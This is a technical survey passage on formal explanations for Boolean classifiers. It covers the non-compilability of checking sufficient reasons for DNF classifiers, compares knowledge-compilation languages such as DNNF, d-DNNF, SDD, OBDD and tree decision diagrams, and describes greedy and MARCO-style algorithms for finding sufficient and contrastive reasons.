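Suppose every DNF classifier had a compiled form of polynomial size on which a program could check in polynomial time whether a partial instance guarantees the decision. The compiled Dₙ would depend only on n, so the advice for formulas of a given length could include the compiled Dₙ for every n up to that length. To decide whether a DNF with n variables is a tautology, a machine would take the compiled Dₙ from the advice, set the switches and run the check. P/poly would then contain coNP. It would also contain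 NP, because a machine can swap its "yes" and "no" answers. By Karp and Lipton's theorem, the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse.

So checking a candidate reason is not compilable for DNF classifiers unless the hierarchy collapses. The same is true of checking whether changes to a given set of features can reverse the decision. For the instance above, changes to x₁, …, xₙ can reverse the decision exactly when ψ is not a tautology.

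The argument applies whichever circuits or diagrams the compiler produces. If a language has a fast test for candidate reasons, as OBDDs and d-DNNF circuits do, then some DNF classifiers have no small equivalent in that language.

It also extends to random forests, which output the majority vote of many decision trees. A separate small tree can represent each cᵢ ∧ tᵢ. Adding m − 1 trees that always vote 1 makes a forest of 2m − 1 trees, which outputs 1 exactly when at least one of the first m trees votes 1. This forest computes Dₙ and is only a constant factor larger than the formula.

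The derivation uses negation to apply a known theorem. Negating a DNF gives a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), an "and" of clauses. A partial instance guarantees output 1 exactly when this CNF implies the clause that is true when at least one of the given values is wrong. De Haan, Bova and colleagues (2015), in *Parameterized Compilability Revisited*, attribute to Selman and Kautz (1996) the theorem that deciding which clauses a fixed CNF implies has no polynomial-size compilation unless the hierarchy collapses.

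Cadoli and colleagues report a related result in which the formula is fixed and a complete instance varies. A satisfying assignment is *minimal* if switching off any one or more of its 1s makes the formula false. Checking whether an assignment is minimal is also complete for the compilability class for coNP. For a classifier, a positive instance is minimal exactly when it is its own minimum-cardinality explanation, as 100 is for the neuron. So if classifiers can be arbitrary formulas, checking whether an instance is its own minimum-cardinality explanation is not compilable either.

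### Checking a reason and finding one

Most people who ask for an explanation have no candidate sufficient reason in mind and want the program to find one. The derivation does not show whether preprocessing can make that search fast.

A program can find a sufficient reason quickly if it can quickly check whether a set of feature values guarantees the decision. It starts with all the values in the instance and tries dropping each in turn, keeping a value only if the decision is no longer guaranteed without it. This takes one check per feature. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) accordingly places finding one sufficient reason among the problems that can be solved with a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver.

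But finding a reason can be easy even when checking one is hard. Any positive instance of Dₙ makes some cᵢ ∧ tᵢ true, and these four values are a sufficient reason. They guarantee the output, and if one were dropped, an instance with every other switch off could get output 0. A program can read this reason directly from the formula without deciding whether the switch values alone would also be enough.

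Other DNF classifiers need some preprocessing. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) prove that finding a sufficient reason is coNP-hard for *decision sets*, which are DNFs with a default output, even when every rule is short. One source of difficulty is that anyone who can find sufficient reasons can also recognise tautologies, because the only sufficient reason for a DNF that is a tautology is the empty set.

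Whether the DNF is a tautology depends only on the classifier, however, so an off-line program can find out in advance. More generally, it can shorten each term of the DNF by dropping literals until no more can be dropped without losing the guarantee of output 1. The shortened terms take up no more space than the original formula. For a positive instance, the on-line program returns any shortened term that the instance satisfies, which is a sufficient reason. For a negative instance, a set of values guarantees output 0 exactly when it contradicts every term. This is easy to check, so the program can drop values one at a time. Finding a sufficient reason is therefore compilable for DNF classifiers, although checking an arbitrary candidate is not.

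This method needs a short DNF to start with. It does not help with a random forest or neural network whose equivalent DNF is exponentially larger. The user also cannot control which reason it returns, and that reason may be much longer than necessary.

Finding a smallest sufficient reason can be hard even on a compiled classifier. The 2024 conference version of *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, by Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, shows that finding a sufficient reason on an OBDD takes polynomial time, but finding one of smallest size is NP-hard. The hardness result treats the OBDD as part of the input, so it does not rule out that further preprocessing would help.

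### Hard cases and ordinary cases

All these results concern the worst case. Liberatore and Schaerf note that preprocessing can still be useful for abduction, because although every method leaves some instances as hard as before, it may simplify many others. When a problem is not compilable, they suggest using a compiled form that gives approximate answers or helps with only some of the queries. They also suggest that a compiler could aim for an exponentially large result and keep the part that fits in memory.

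The classifier Dₙ is an extreme case because it contains every possible three-literal term. With 20 ordinary features it has 9,120 switches, and training on real data is unlikely to produce such a classifier. The theorem shows only that no method can guarantee a small compiled form for every DNF classifier.

Worst-case complexity also seems to be a poor predictor of how solvers perform in practice. An earlier survey by Marques-Silva, *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), sorts classifier families into three groups by how hard it is to find one sufficient reason. Decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotone classifiers have polynomial-time algorithms. The problem is hard in theory for decision lists and tree ensembles, but logical encodings make it efficient in practice. For a few other families, the existing algorithms are also too slow in practice, at least on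 large classifiers.

A theory of typical cases would be more informative than worst-case results or individual experiments. Chen (2003), in *A Theory of Average-Case Compilability in Knowledge Representation*, developed one for comparing logical languages "on average". Applying such a theory to classifiers would require a realistic probability distribution over the classifiers people train, which is difficult to specify.

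### Small parameters

Another approach is to identify what makes the hard cases hard and measure it with a number k, called a parameter. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) × nᶜ, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant and f can grow arbitrarily fast. When k is small, the algorithm may be fast even though the problem is NP-hard in general.

Chen's *Parameter Compilation* connects this idea with compilation by treating the information that arrives early as the parameter. Every compilable problem is then fixed-parameter tractable, but the converse fails unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. One of Chen's examples is the satisfiability of formulas with three-literal clauses, where only the number of variables is available at compile time. A table of answers for all such formulas would make the problem easy, but it would be exponentially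 large. Chen proves that no polynomial-size compilation exists unless the hierarchy collapses.

Chen's framework still requires the compiled form to have polynomial size. Arteche Echeverría studies a looser condition that lets the size depend on k in any way. This condition comes from Chen's earlier 2005 paper. De Haan and colleagues apply it to the clauses that a fixed CNF implies, and so, by the correspondence above, to candidate reasons for a DNF classifier.

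One parameter that restores compilability in this sense is *incidence treewidth*, the treewidth of a graph that has a node for each variable and each clause, with every clause connected to its variables. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and a graph in which all n nodes are connected to each other has treewidth n − 1. Dₙ has an incidence treewidth of at least n − 1 because every pair of ordinary features occurs together in some term. A classifier whose terms overlap less can have a much smaller incidence treewidth.

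A compiler can sometimes reduce the treewidth by finding all the single literals that the formula implies and using them to simplify it. De Haan and colleagues tried this on several benchmark formulas. The approximate treewidth fell from 85 to 12 for a formula with 8,564 variables and 28,927 clauses, but only from 35 to 22 for another. Finding the implied literals is hard, but the compiler runs off-line and has unlimited time.

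Taking the length of the query as the parameter does not make compilation feasible. The tables of short candidate reasons described earlier grow too fast, because the exponent of n in their size increases with k, the number of features allowed in a reason. De Haan and colleagues show that no other compilation method can avoid this kind of growth in general, under a complexity assumption more specialised than the non-collapse of the polynomial hierarchy.

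Ordyniak and colleagues study parameters for finding explanations directly from the classifier, without a compilation step. Their results for sufficient reasons include the following:

| Classifier | Finding a sufficient reason | Finding a smallest one | Parameter that makes both tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial | NP-hard | Number of leaves with the rarer output |
| OBDD | Polynomial | NP-hard | Width of the diagram |
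| Decision set or list | coNP-hard | coNP-hard | Number of rules |
| Random forest | coNP-hard | coNP-hard | Number of trees and size of the largest tree, together |

Limiting the size of the explanation again does not help. For random forests, finding a smallest sufficient reason remains coNP-hard even if every tree has constant size and the reason may contain only a constant number of features. The difficulty comes from how the trees' votes combine.

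The positive results follow from a general theorem about Boolean circuits, including circuits with a constant number of gates that take a majority vote. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the circuit's *rank-width*, another measure of how simply a graph is connected. A random forest becomes a circuit with one majority gate and rank-width at most 3 × 2ˢ, where s is the number of leaves with the rarer output, added up over all the trees. For 100 trees with ten such leaves each, this bound is 3 × 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too large for the theorem to give a useful guarantee.

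## Which languages are classifiers compiled into?

A compiled language is a class of circuits or diagrams that obey certain structural rules. Stricter rules make more operations fast but usually make the circuits larger. Darwiche and Marquis compared more than a dozen languages on both counts in their 2002 *knowledge compilation map*. They advise listing the operations an application needs, finding the languages that perform all of them in polynomial time, and choosing the one with the smallest circuits. *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) still describes the map as the standard reference for placing such languages.

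### What the map measures

The map compares languages by *succinctness*. Language L₁ is at least as succinct as language L₂ if there is a polynomial p such that every circuit in L₂ with s edges has an equivalent circuit in L₁ with at most p(s) edges. The definition only requires the circuit in L₁ to exist, and finding it may take much longer than polynomial time.

The map also records which operations take polynomial time. Queries return information about a circuit:

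- *Consistency*: does the circuit have a satisfying assignment? For a classifier, does any instance get the output 1?
- *Implicant test*: does a given partial instance guarantee the output 1?
- *Counting*: how many satisfying assignments are there?
- *Enumeration*: what are they, listed one after another?
- *Optimisation*: if every feature value has a cost and the costs add up, which satisfying assignment is cheapest?

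Transformations produce a new circuit:

- *Conditioning* replaces some variables by given truth values.
- *Forgetting* removes a variable. The new circuit is true when at least one value of that variable would have made the old circuit true.
- *Conjunction* and *disjunction* join circuits with "and" or "or".
- *Negation* reverses the output.

The original 2002 map did not include optimisation. Audemard and colleagues include it among the operations that explanations need, in a version that returns a circuit representing all the optimal assignments. They also require enumeration to take only polynomial time between one assignment and the next, whereas the 2002 definition limited only the total time.

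Conditioning is especially useful because it lets a program use simple queries to answer harder ones. For example, a program can enumerate satisfying assignments by fixing the variables one at a time and checking consistency after each step. It drops any branch that fails the check, so every branch it keeps leads to at least one satisfying assignment. With n variables and m satisfying assignments, the number of checks is proportional to m × n. *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2024) examines a language that has a fast implicant test and fast enumeration but no polynomial-time conditioning, and concludes that the language is therefore not a good target for compilation.

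### DNNF: and-gates whose inputs share no variables

A DNNF circuit is an NNF circuit in which every and-gate is decomposable. *Tractable Circuits in Database Theory* (2024) points out that such a gate is what database researchers call a Cartesian product: its satisfying assignments are all the combinations of one satisfying assignment from each input. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) has a small example:

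[(¬a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ ¬b)] ∧ [c ∨ (¬c ∧ d)]

The left half has two satisfying assignments for a and b (01 and 10), and the right half has three for c and d (10, 11 and 01). Each assignment on the left can be combined with any assignment on the right.

Because the inputs combine freely, a program can check consistency in one pass up the circuit. In the example, it marks the four literals in the left half as satisfiable, then the two and-gates above them, then the or-gate. It does the same in the right half, then marks the top gate.

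Optimisation works the same way. The minimum-weight assignment for an and-gate combines the minimum-weight assignments for its inputs, so the program adds weights at and-gates and takes the minimum at or-gates. Suppose that setting a variable to 1 has weight 1 and setting it to 0 has weight 0. The minimum weight is 1 in each half, so it is 2 for the whole circuit. If the circuit represents a classifier, this is also the distance from the instance 0000 to the nearest positive instance.

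To forget a variable x in a DNNF circuit, a program replaces both x and ¬x with "true" everywhere. This is safe because at most one input of any and-gate contains x, so the value chosen for that input cannot conflict with the others. The neuron from the earlier sections has the formula [¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)] ∨ [C ∧ A ∧ B]. Forgetting C leaves (A ∨ B) ∨ (A ∧ B), which simplifies to A ∨ B. So whenever A or B is 1, some value of C gives a positive decision.

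Forgetting is useful when the logical description of a classifier contains auxiliary variables. For example, Audemard and colleagues' encoding of random forests has a variable for each tree and each class, which records whether the tree votes for that class. Explanations should mention only features, so the program has to remove these variables.

DNNF circuits have no fast implicant test unless P = NP, because every DNF is a DNNF circuit, including the classifier Dₙ of the previous section, for which the test is coNP-hard. But a program can quickly check whether a partial instance guarantees the output 0 by conditioning on the given values and checking whether any satisfying assignment remains. Darwiche and Marquis require every target language to have a fast version of this check, which they call *clausal entailment*. CNF does not meet this requirement unless P = NP.

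### OR-decomposability and negation

To check guarantees of output 1 in the same way, a program would need a DNNF circuit for the negative decisions. The obvious approach is to negate the circuit using De Morgan's laws, which means exchanging "and" with "or" and each variable with its negation. For the neuron this gives:

[C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B)] ∧ [¬C ∨ ¬A ∨ ¬B]

Negation turns the original circuit's and-gates into or-gates, whose inputs still share no variables. Negating a DNNF circuit therefore gives an *OR-decomposable* circuit, and vice versa. The negated DNNF circuit is usually not decomposable. In this example, both inputs of its top and-gate contain A, B and C.

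OR-decomposability makes it easy to check whether a circuit is true for every assignment. If two formulas share no variables and each can be false, one assignment can make both false. So an or-gate in such a circuit is always true exactly when at least one of its inputs is always true, and an and-gate is always true exactly when all its inputs are. Conditioning the circuit on some values and then running this check tests whether those values form an implicant. For B = 0 and C = 1, C makes the first bracket above true and ¬B makes the second true, so these two values guarantee that the negated circuit outputs 1 and hence that the neuron outputs 0.

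A DNF is decomposable and a CNF is OR-decomposable if no term or clause repeats a variable. This is why consistency is easy for DNFs and the implicant test is easy for CNFs.

De Morgan's laws only change which of the two properties a circuit has, so they do not provide a DNNF circuit for both decisions. In *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas*, Bova, Capelli and colleagues (2014) constructed short CNFs for which every DNNF circuit has exponential size. The negation of such a CNF is a short DNF and hence a small DNNF circuit. A classifier can therefore have a small DNNF circuit for one decision even though every DNNF circuit for the other is exponentially large.

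Their CNFs also consist of *prime implicates*, the shortest clauses that a formula implies. This settled whether every list of prime implicates has a DNNF circuit of polynomial size, a question Darwiche and Marquis had left open.

### d-DNNF: or-gates that never count twice

A d-DNNF circuit is also deterministic, so a program can count its satisfying assignments by multiplying at and-gates and adding at or-gates, as it did for the neuron.

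In the example with a, b, c and d, the gate for a and b has 1 + 1 = 2 satisfying assignments. At the gate c ∨ (¬c ∧ d), the input c covers two assignments, because d can take either value, and ¬c ∧ d adds one more, making three. The whole circuit therefore has 2 × 3 = 6. Programs can account for such free variables by *smoothing* the circuit, which makes all inputs of each or-gate mention the same variables. For instance, c becomes c ∧ (d ∨ ¬d). Smoothing takes polynomial time and keeps the circuit decomposable and deterministic. *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (de Colnet, Szeider and Zhang, 2025) describes counting on d-DNNF circuits as a linear-time operation.

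The program can also test for implicants by counting. It conditions the circuit on a partial instance that leaves k features open. If the count is then 2ᵏ, the partial instance guarantees the decision, and if the count is 0, it guarantees the opposite decision. So a single d-DNNF circuit is enough to check guarantees of either output, even if one for the negation is hard to build.

In exchange, d-DNNF circuits can be larger than DNNF circuits. If every DNF had a polynomial-size d-DNNF circuit, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, by the previous section's argument applied to the implicant test on that circuit.

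They also can't forget variables as quickly as DNNF circuits can. The neuron's top or-gate is deterministic only because its two sides require different values of C. Once C is forgotten, A = B = 1 makes both sides true, so the gate is no longer deterministic. Darwiche and Marquis prove that, unless P = NP, no method can forget even one variable from every d-DNNF circuit in polynomial time while keeping the circuit deterministic.

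This is less of a problem for auxiliary variables such as the trees' votes. An instance determines how every tree votes, so it corresponds to exactly one assignment of the auxiliary variables. The number of satisfying assignments is the same with or without them, so a program that only counts assignments can leave them in the circuit.

Determinism can also be hard to check in a circuit. Capelli, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *A canonical generalization of OBDD* that deciding whether a given or-gate of a DNNF circuit is deterministic is coNP-complete.

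### Decision-DNNF: what current compilers produce

A decision-DNNF circuit avoids this difficulty because each of its or-gates has the form (x ∧ N₁) ∨ (¬x ∧ N₀), where x occurs in neither N₁ nor N₀. These gates are always deterministic, like the nodes of an OBDD. The circuit also contains decomposable and-gates, which join parts that share no variables.

According to *Enhancing Query Efficiency for d-DNNF Representations Through Preprocessing* (2026), the compilers C2D, Dsharp, d4 and SharpSAT-TD all produce decision-DNNF circuits, though people usually call their output d-DNNF. Converting a decision-DNNF circuit into the usual d-DNNF notation takes linear time, so every query that is fast on d-DNNF is also fast on decision-DNNF.

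The restriction to decision gates can make circuits larger. A *free binary decision diagram* (FBDD) tests each variable at most once on any path but may use different orders on different paths. *Restructuring Tree Decision Diagrams* (Berkholz and Micun, 2026) cites a result that any decision-DNNF circuit has an equivalent FBDD of at most *quasipolynomial* size. For a circuit of size s, this means growth such as s^(log s), which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than exponential. When s = 1,000 and logarithms are base 2, s^(log s) is about 10³⁰, while 2ˢ is about 10³⁰¹.

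Darwiche and Marquis report that some functions have small d-DNNF circuits but require exponentially large FBDDs. The conversion above implies that decision-DNNF circuits for these functions must grow faster than any polynomial. So compilers that use only decision gates cannot produce some of the small circuits that d-DNNF allows in principle.

The conversion also means that a decision-DNNF circuit has a negation of at most quasipolynomial size. Swapping the two final outputs of an FBDD negates it, and the result is still a decision-DNNF circuit.

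### OBDD: one order for all paths

An OBDD tests the variables in the same order on every path. For any given order, each function has exactly one smallest OBDD, so a program can compare two functions by reducing both diagrams to their smallest form and checking whether they are the same. According to *The Language of Search* (2011), this comparison takes constant time when the diagrams share an order and polynomial time when they do not.

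If two OBDDs use the same variable order, a program can also combine them with "and" or "or". It moves through both diagrams at once and creates a node for each pair of nodes it reaches together, so the size of the result is at most about the product of their sizes. A compiler can therefore translate the parts of a classifier separately and then combine them.

The shared order is essential. If two banks compile their classifiers into OBDDs with different variable orders, deciding whether any applicant would be accepted by both is NP-complete, even though each OBDD is easy to use on its own.

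The choice of order can also have an enormous effect on size. Consider a classifier with 2n features in n pairs, which gives a positive decision when both features of at least one pair are 1:

(x₁ ∧ y₁) ∨ (x₂ ∧ y₂) ∨ … ∨ (xₙ ∧ yₙ)

In the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₙ, yₙ, the OBDD has one node for each feature:

- At xᵢ, the value 1 leads to yᵢ and the value 0 leads to the next pair.
- At yᵢ, the value 1 leads to output 1 and the value 0 leads to the next pair.
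- After the last pair, the output is 0.

The diagram has 2n decision nodes because a path ends as soon as one pair is complete, so all paths that reach the next pair can share the same nodes, whatever the earlier values were.

Now suppose the order is x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ. After testing all the x-features, the diagram needs a separate node for each of their 2ⁿ possible combinations of values, because each combination leaves a different condition on the y-features. For n = 3, x = 101 leaves y₁ ∨ y₃, while x = 110 leaves y₁ ∨ y₂.

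The tests of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ require 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹ nodes, or 2ⁿ − 1 altogether. The y-tests require the same numbers in reverse, since fewer conditions remain as the path continues. The total is 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 decision nodes. For three pairs this is 14 nodes instead of 6, and for twenty pairs it is 2,097,150 instead of 40. Darwiche and Marquis use a similar function, which is true when xᵢ = yᵢ for every i, to show that fixing the order in advance can increase size exponentially.

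A decision-DNNF circuit can represent this classifier's negative decisions without depending on such a choice. A negative decision requires ¬(xᵢ ∧ yᵢ) for every i. These n conditions share no variables, so a single and-gate can join n small diagrams without ordering the pairs.

### SDD: decisions on groups of variables

A sentential decision diagram (SDD) replaces the order with a *vtree*, a binary tree that has one variable at each leaf. At its root, the vtree divides the variables into a left group and a right group, and it divides each of these again further down. An SDD branches on a condition about the whole left group. At its top, it has the form

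(p₁ ∧ s₁) ∨ (p₂ ∧ s₂) ∨ … ∨ (pₖ ∧ sₖ)

where the pᵢ concern the left group and the sᵢ the right group. For every assignment to the left group, exactly one pᵢ is true. The pᵢ and sᵢ are smaller SDDs that follow the lower parts of the vtree.

With two pairs of features, the classifier above could have x₁ and y₁ in the left group. Its SDD then has p₁ = x₁ ∧ y₁ with s₁ = true, and p₂ = ¬(x₁ ∧ y₁) with s₂ = x₂ ∧ y₂. An OBDD is the special case in which each left group contains a single variable X, so the conditions are X and ¬X. Berkholz and Micun (2026) note in *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* that SDDs can be smaller than OBDDs and still support conjunction, disjunction and negation in polynomial time. For some functions the difference in size is exponential.

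Because exactly one pᵢ is true, a program can compute the negation by keeping every pᵢ and replacing every sᵢ with its negation. In the example, s₁ becomes false and s₂ becomes ¬(x₂ ∧ y₂), which gives the correct condition for a negative decision. This does not work for an ordinary deterministic or-gate, because some assignments may make none of its inputs true, and the negation must include those assignments too.

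SDDs also have a canonical form for each vtree, but it is less convenient than that of OBDDs. Capelli and colleagues explain that it can be exponentially larger than the smallest equivalent SDD. Even conditioning can take more than polynomial time if the result must also be canonical. A compiler can avoid these problems by using non-canonical SDDs, but it then loses the simplest way to check whether two SDDs are equivalent.

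### Prime implicants: a list instead of a circuit

The *prime implicants* of a classifier are the shortest partial instances that guarantee the output 1. A classifier can also be compiled into a list of all its prime implicants, joined by "or". The neuron has three: A ∧ ¬C, B ∧ ¬C and A ∧ B. To test whether a partial instance guarantees the output 1, a program checks whether the instance contains one of the terms in the list. Two classifiers are equivalent exactly when their lists are the same.

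Counting the positive instances is still hard because the terms overlap. Each of the neuron's three terms covers two instances, but all three cover 110, so there are only four positive instances.

The list can also be very long. For example, a classifier might output 1 when an odd number of its n features are 1. Changing any single feature reverses the decision, so a positive decision is guaranteed only when every feature is fixed. Each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ positive instances is therefore a prime implicant. An OBDD for the same classifier needs only 2n − 1 decision nodes, because its nodes only need to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

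A list of prime implicants can be long even when the classifier has a short DNF. Darwiche and Marquis use a family of formulas of which the simplest case is

(p₁ ∧ q₁) ∨ … ∨ (pₖ ∧ qₖ) ∨ (¬p₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬pₖ)

This formula has k + 1 terms but 2ᵏ + k prime implicants, so for k = 10 there are 11 terms and 1,034 prime implicants. Adding a variable x to each pᵢ ∧ qᵢ and ¬x to the last term reduces the number of prime implicants to 11. Forgetting x restores the original formula and its 1,034 prime implicants. Forgetting even one variable can therefore make the list of prime implicants exponentially longer.

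### The languages side by side

The table shows which operations take polynomial time. "No" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, in some cases assuming that P and NP differ. Entries for operations on two diagrams are for SDDs with the same vtree or OBDDs with the same variable order.

| Operation | DNNF | d-DNNF | SDD | OBDD | Prime implicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
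| Implicant test | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enumeration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding a cheapest satisfying assignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equivalence of two circuits | No | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditioning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forgetting one variable | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forgetting any number of variables | Yes | No | No | No | No |
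| Conjunction of two circuits | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disjunction of two circuits | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Negation | No | Open | Yes | Yes | No |

The SDD column combines results from Capelli and colleagues with those of Berkholz and Micun, and most of the table's other results come from Darwiche and Marquis. The results in the row on minimum-weight assignments follow from decomposability, which all five languages have.

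DNNF is the most succinct of the circuits and diagrams, followed by d-DNNF, SDD and OBDD. Lists of prime implicants do not fit into this order. They are never much smaller than the best DNNF circuit, but some functions have short lists and only exponentially large OBDDs, while the odd-number classifier has a small OBDD but exponentially many prime implicants.

Based on the table, d-DNNF suits a user who wants to check candidate reasons and compute SHAP scores, because it is the most succinct of the five languages with both an implicant test and counting. A DNNF circuit is enough if the user only wants the nearest positive instance for rejected applicants. A user has reason to accept the larger size of an SDD or OBDD when comparing a classifier with a later version, or when combining it with a background constraint given as a second circuit.

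### Can d-DNNF circuits be negated?

Darwiche and Marquis asked in 2002 whether every d-DNNF circuit can be negated in polynomial time. Vinall-Smeeth (2024) showed in *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* that not every structured d-DNNF circuit can be. In a structured circuit, all and-gates divide their variables according to one vtree. SDDs are a special case of structured d-DNNF circuits.

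For every n, there is a function with a structured d-DNNF circuit of size n whose negation requires a structured circuit of size roughly n^(log n) or more. This holds even if the circuit for the negation uses a different vtree and is not deterministic. These functions cannot have small SDDs, because negating a small SDD would produce a small structured circuit. Vinall-Smeeth thus also showed that structured d-DNNF is strictly more succinct than SDD, which had been an open question since at least 2015. The proof does not rule out a larger gap, even an exponential one.

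Disjunction and forgetting fail in a similar way. If f and g have small structured d-DNNF circuits with the same vtree, then (x ∧ f) ∨ (¬x ∧ g), where x is a new variable, also has a small one. Forgetting x gives f ∨ g, which can require a circuit of more than polynomial size.

Vinall-Smeeth describes the question of negation as still open for d-DNNF circuits without a common vtree, and calls extending the proof to them a daunting task. The newer results below also concern circuits with a vtree, so they do not settle the question.

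Onaka, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *An And-Sum Circuit with Signed Edges That Is More Succinct than SDD*, avoid the problem by replacing or-gates with sums whose inputs can have a plus or minus sign. Every gate's value must always be 0 or 1. The negation of f is then 1 − f, which takes constant time to construct.

Counting still works, because a program can subtract counts as well as add them. Over four variables, x₁ ∧ x₂ has 4 satisfying assignments, so 1 − (x₁ ∧ x₂) has 16 − 4 = 12. These circuits are more succinct than structured d-DNNF circuits, and every operation of the 2002 map that takes polynomial time on SDDs also takes polynomial time on them. But optimising by taking the minimum over a gate's inputs can now give the wrong answer, because an input with a minus sign may remove the assignment with the lowest value.

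### Tree decision diagrams

Capelli and colleagues wanted a language that uses a vtree but keeps the convenient canonical form of OBDDs. In their *tree decision diagrams* (TDDs), each vtree node has a set of classes, and the diagram sorts the assignments to the variables below that node into these classes. A class at a higher node consists of pairs of classes, one from each of the node's two children, and no pair belongs to more than one class.

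For example, the diagram for the classifier with n pairs of features needs only two classes at every level, however many pairs there are. For each pair, one class is "both features are 1" and the other is everything else. For a larger group, the classes are "some pair is complete" and "no pair is complete".

This rule makes negation easy. A program works up the vtree, putting every pair not yet in a class into an extra class, which represents the negation at the root. TDDs allow the same polynomial-time transformations as OBDDs. Each function has a unique smallest TDD for a given vtree, which a program can find in polynomial time. Joining two canonical TDDs and reducing the result to canonical form also takes polynomial time, unlike the same operation on canonical SDDs.

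Formulas with low treewidth can be compiled efficiently into TDDs. For a CNF with n variables, m clauses and treewidth k, Capelli and colleagues construct a TDD with at most 2ᵏ classes at each vtree node, in time 2^(O(k)) × m × n. OBDDs have no comparable guarantee. TiDiDi, a program that compiles formulas into TDDs, did well in the 2026 Model Counting Competition, according to *Restructuring Tree Decision Diagrams*.

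The same paper bounds how much smaller TDDs can be than OBDDs. Its method converts a TDD into an OBDD by working up the vtree and joining the OBDDs for the two sides of each node. It tests the variables of the larger side first, then attaches a copy of the smaller side's diagram for each class of the larger side. Because the method copies only the smaller side, the resulting OBDD has size O((√n × w)^(log n + 2)) for n variables and at most w classes per node. TDDs are therefore at most quasipolynomially smaller than OBDDs, whereas some functions have SDDs that are exponentially smaller than any TDD.

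TDDs have one advantage over SDDs. Berkholz and Micun give a polynomial-time algorithm that checks whether two TDDs with different vtrees are equivalent, and nobody knows of one for SDDs or structured d-DNNF circuits. For unrestricted d-DNNF circuits, Darwiche and Marquis mention a randomised polynomial-time equivalence test, but no deterministic one is known.

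## How are reasons for a decision computed from a compiled classifier?

If a compiled classifier has a fast implicant test, a program can find a sufficient reason with the greedy algorithm described earlier, which tries to drop the instance's values one at a time. The algorithm needs n tests for n features.

For the neuron that outputs 1 when A + B − C ≥ 1 and the instance A = 1, B = 0, C = 0, the run looks like this:

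| Value removed | Values left | Positive outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | B = 0, C = 0 | 1 of 2 | Put A = 1 back |
| B = 0 | A = 1, C = 0 | 2 of 2 | Leave B = 0 out |
| C = 0 | A = 1 | 3 of 4 | Put C = 0 back |

The sufficient reason is {A = 1, C = 0}. The program needs only one pass because later removals leave fewer values to guarantee the decision, so a value that was necessary when checked remains necessary.

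The order of the tests can change the result. For the instance 110, where any two values are enough, testing A first gives {B = 1, C = 0} and testing C first gives {A = 1, B = 1}. A bank that would rather mention income than age in its explanations can therefore test age first, so that age appears only if the other values are not enough.

A similar algorithm finds a contrastive reason. It starts by letting every feature change, then tries to fix the features at their original values one by one. A feature stays fixed if changing the features that are still free can reverse the decision. For the instance 100, A = 1 and B = 0 can both be fixed because 101 is a negative instance. Fixing C = 0 too would leave only the original instance, so C must stay free and the contrastive reason is {C}. Trying the features in the order C, B, A gives the other contrastive reason, {A}.

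### Running the tests on a d-DNNF circuit

In *Tractable Explanations for d-DNNF Classifiers*, Huang, Izza and colleagues (2022) showed that both algorithms take polynomial time on any language with fast conditioning, consistency testing and validity testing. A circuit is valid if it is true for every assignment. A set of values guarantees the output 1 if conditioning the circuit on those values makes it valid, and the output 0 if conditioning makes it inconsistent.

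On a d-DNNF circuit, each test takes one or two passes over the circuit. For a classifier with 256 features and a circuit with a million edges, finding one reason takes a few hundred million elementary steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

Huang and colleagues also extend the result to classifiers with several classes, each with its own circuit. If every instance belongs to exactly one class, a set of feature values guarantees class p exactly when it makes the circuit of every other class inconsistent. The program no longer needs a validity test, so DNNF circuits are enough.

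To list several reasons, Huang and colleagues adapt a method called MARCO. It relies on the fact that, for any set of features, either their values guarantee the decision or changes to the other features can reverse it. A SAT solver picks a set by solving a formula that contains no description of the classifier, and the program then checks which case applies. If the values guarantee the decision, the program shrinks the set to a sufficient reason; otherwise, it shrinks the set of other features to a contrastive reason. It then adds a clause to the formula so that the solver never again picks a set that leads to the same reason.

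Their example is equivalent to x₄ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃), with the negative instance 0000:

| Set picked | Reason found | Rule for later sets |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | Sufficient: {4} | Leave out 4 |
| {1, 2, 3} | Sufficient: {2, 3} | Leave out 2 or 3 |
| {1, 3} | Contrastive: {2, 4} | Include 2 or 4 |
| {1, 2} | Contrastive: {3, 4} | Include 3 or 4 |

No set obeys all four rules, so a fifth call to the solver ends the search.

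In this example, as in every case, each sufficient reason shares a feature with each contrastive reason. If the two had no feature in common, changing the features in the contrastive reason could reverse the decision while leaving every value in the sufficient reason unchanged. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive reason, and vice versa.

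Huang and colleagues tested their algorithms on 19 public datasets. For each one they trained a decision tree, translated it into a d-DNNF circuit and an SDD, and listed all the reasons for a random tenth of the instances. They also ran Anchor, a heuristic explainer whose explanations have no logical guarantee. Four of the datasets show the range of results, with average times in seconds per instance:

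| Dataset | Features | d-DNNF nodes | SDD nodes | Reasons of both kinds | d-DNNF time | SDD time | Anchor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
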